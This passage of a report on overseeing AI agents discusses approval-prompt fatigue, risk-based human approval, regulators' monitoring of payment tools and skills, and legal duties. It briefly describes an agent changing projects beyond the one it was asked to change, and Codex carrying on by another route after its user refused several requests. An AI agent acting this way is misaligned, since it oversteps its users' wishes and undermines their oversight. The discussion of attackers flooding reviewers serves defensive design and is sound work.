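Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Careful users would also approve most requests if most are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove fatigue, though people often take it as proof. If ten out of 1,000 requests are harmful, someone who refuses nine of the ten and allows everything else approves 99.1% of requests, compared with 100% for someone who refuses nothing. The share of harmful requests that people refuse would be much more informative than the share of all requests that they approve.

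Even a well-considered decision about permissions may not determine what an agent does. One interview participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed but the participant did not want. Narrower permissions would have helped in this case.

In the other case, a participant refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The participant couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to look for another way, for instance when it can finish the job without a confidential file. But "don't open this password file" is different from "don't do anything that needs my password", and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't distinguish them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let users say which they mean. For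 the second kind of refusal, the system should also remove the agent's access, so that no other route works.

### Which actions need a person

There is a good case for asking a person before every consequential action. The person may notice a mistake that the permission rules allow, such as changing customer C-1024 instead of C-1042. They may also know something that isn't in the model's context, and they can take responsibility for the decision. If an action can't be undone, only a check beforehand can prevent the loss.

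Frequent approval prompts wear down the attention that the check depends on. Research on browser warnings has found the same effect with repeated exposure. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by flooding a reviewer with requests or giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary. Approval also takes time. If an employee spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 address changes a day, the checks take almost three hours, and ten seconds may not be enough. A prompt that shows only "C-1024" and a new address looks normal even when it is wrong, and the employee would have to open the customer's message to see the mistake.

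Approving low-risk actions automatically could free people to look harder at the rest. Whether this makes the shop safer depends on how much more carefully they then look. In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. An automatic filter approves 950 as low-risk and wrongly lets one harmful request through:

| | Requests shown to the person | Harmful ones among them | Share the person catches | Harmful actions that go ahead |
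|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Filter, and the person reads more carefully | 50 | 4 | 75% | 2 |
| Filter, and the person reads no more carefully | 50 | 4 | 20% | 4.2 |

If reviewers pay closer attention, the filter halves the number of harmful actions despite its own mistake. Otherwise, it saves time but makes the result slightly worse.

There is little measured evidence, and some of it is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared having users approve each action, having a model review actions automatically, and having users write rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The users' rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decisions until the agent was running, and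 they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

This is evidence against expecting users to write good rules from scratch. It doesn't show that fixed limits fail, because a rule that makes the agent ask first is not a fixed limit. Salerno and colleagues don't say whether automated review did better than approving each action, and people may be more careless in a simulated day, with no real data to lose, than they would be at work. A more useful trial would hide harmful requests among ordinary ones, vary the number of prompts, and measure what share of the harmful requests people catch and how many legitimate tasks each method delays.

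Experts from 13 countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommend matching oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. They describe oversight through prior approval, supervision while the agent runs, batch review and AI-assisted review. IMDA's guidance lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

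The shop could apply this by letting the agent change single addresses without asking, because the history table makes them easy to restore. An employee would check a random sample of the changes each morning. The tool would stop and ask if the agent tried to change 50 addresses in a minute, and a person would approve every refund above a certain amount. Salerno and colleagues add that the approval prompt should state whether the action can be undone and how. An employee who reads "Refund £400 to a new card, can't be reversed" can judge the request better than one who sees only the name of a tool and a customer number.

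The Singapore group would also relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible for address changes, where the shop can tolerate an occasional mistake and learns from each one. It is much riskier where a rare mistake could be disastrous. An agent may complete thousands of tasks before it first meets the conditions that lead it to delete a database, so its good record is weak evidence of how it will act then. Past approvals are an even weaker reason to relax the rules, because people may have clicked "allow" out of habit or haste, as Salerno and colleagues point out. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This fits a shift from prior approval to supervision, which only works for actions slow enough to interrupt.

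### Monitoring payment tools

Companies can watch their own agents, but a financial regulator also wants to know early if agents across the economy are starting to move money. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England tried out the count of public payment servers mentioned earlier. In that project, Stein had a language model sort the servers by how much they can do without a person:

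| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Show information, such as past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe |
| 4 | Send money directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet |

By February 2026 the count had reached 1,578. Growth at level 4 would probably concern regulators most, since cryptocurrency transfers get less oversight than other payments.

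The method's main advantage is speed. A Coinbase wallet server appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official one and well before the company announced its agent wallet on its website. Surveys of regulated firms can take months or years to pick up such a change. Reading public code is also cheap and doesn't require any company's permission.

But the counts are rough. Human checkers agreed with the model's payment labels in 83% of cases, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42. Stein gives the model an example in which a server with almost no documentation counts as having no payment function, so the monitor probably misses some badly documented payment servers. Like other counts of published tools, this one leaves out private tools and doesn't measure use, so Stein presents the method as an early scan that can help a regulator decide where to ask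 for interviews or usage data.

Stein suggests judging risks to financial stability by tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or hours, and signs that many agents act in the same way at once. One danger, still theoretical, is that thousands of agents running on the same model could react alike to bad news about a bank and withdraw money faster than people would.

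### Why a browser is harder to monitor

A payment tool's purpose is clear from its arguments, which include an amount and a recipient. A company can therefore cap the amount, a regulator can ask for a person's authentication above a threshold, and a monitor can count the tool as a payment tool. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about structured tools in general, saying that the service can identify the caller, check the arguments and record the request.

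A browser tool may have only a function for clicking, and its catalogue entry doesn't show what agents click on. Monitoring for payment tools would miss it even if agents used it for most of their purchases. As general-purpose tools take a growing share of downloads, monitoring only the tools will reveal less about what agents do.

Blocking is difficult for the same reason. A company can switch off a cryptocurrency tool without affecting other work, but switching off the browser would also stop the agent from reading web pages. Stein expects future permission systems to consider context, for example by allowing clicks on a timetable but requiring approval before a checkout. Such a system would have to recognise checkout pages reliably, even when their owners have disguised them.

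The website or bank that an agent uses can better observe what the agent does, if it can recognise it as an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that websites can verify where they come from. If other developers did the same, a payment company could count purchases by signed agents, whichever tool they used. It would still miss agents that don't sign their requests, and criminals have a strong reason to leave theirs unsigned.

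### Published skills

Stein suggests that monitors also track skills, the published instructions for carrying out a workflow with an agent's tools. A skill can reveal a purpose that isn't apparent from a general tool. For example, an agent needs only an ordinary browser to file a tax return through the tax office's website, but a published skill for doing this would include the site, the forms and the steps. A sudden increase in such skills could warn the tax office before the returns arrive.

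Counts of skills would have the same gaps as counts of tools, and a capable agent can navigate a website without a skill. Copied skills would also inflate the counts. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others, which found that developers commonly copy skills and adapt the working instructions but leave the rules on what the agent must not do largely unchanged. A monitor should therefore group near-identical skills before counting them.

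That finding also means that a sensible safety rule in a popular skill can spread to many agents, as can the omission of one. But a skill is text that the model reads, so an agent told to "ask before submitting the return" may still submit it without asking, however many people have copied the skill.

### Legal duties

So far, the law requires few of these controls specifically for agents. Official guidance in Singapore, China and elsewhere recommends least privilege, but doesn't make it enforceable in its own right. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The people who oversee these systems must be able to interrupt them and override or reverse their output.

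Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They would probably never cover the shop's support agent, because correcting delivery addresses isn't among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but they bind the companies that develop the models, not a shop that uses one.

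Older laws that don't mention agents matter more for now. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires a company to protect personal data against accidental loss and alteration, whether the mistake is an employee's or an agent's. If the shop's agent wiped the customer table, the shop would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law requires security appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't prescribe measures such as a separate database account for the agent or a 30-day wait before deletions. A shop that had given an unsupervised agent full access to its only copy of the data would find it hard to show that its security was appropriate.
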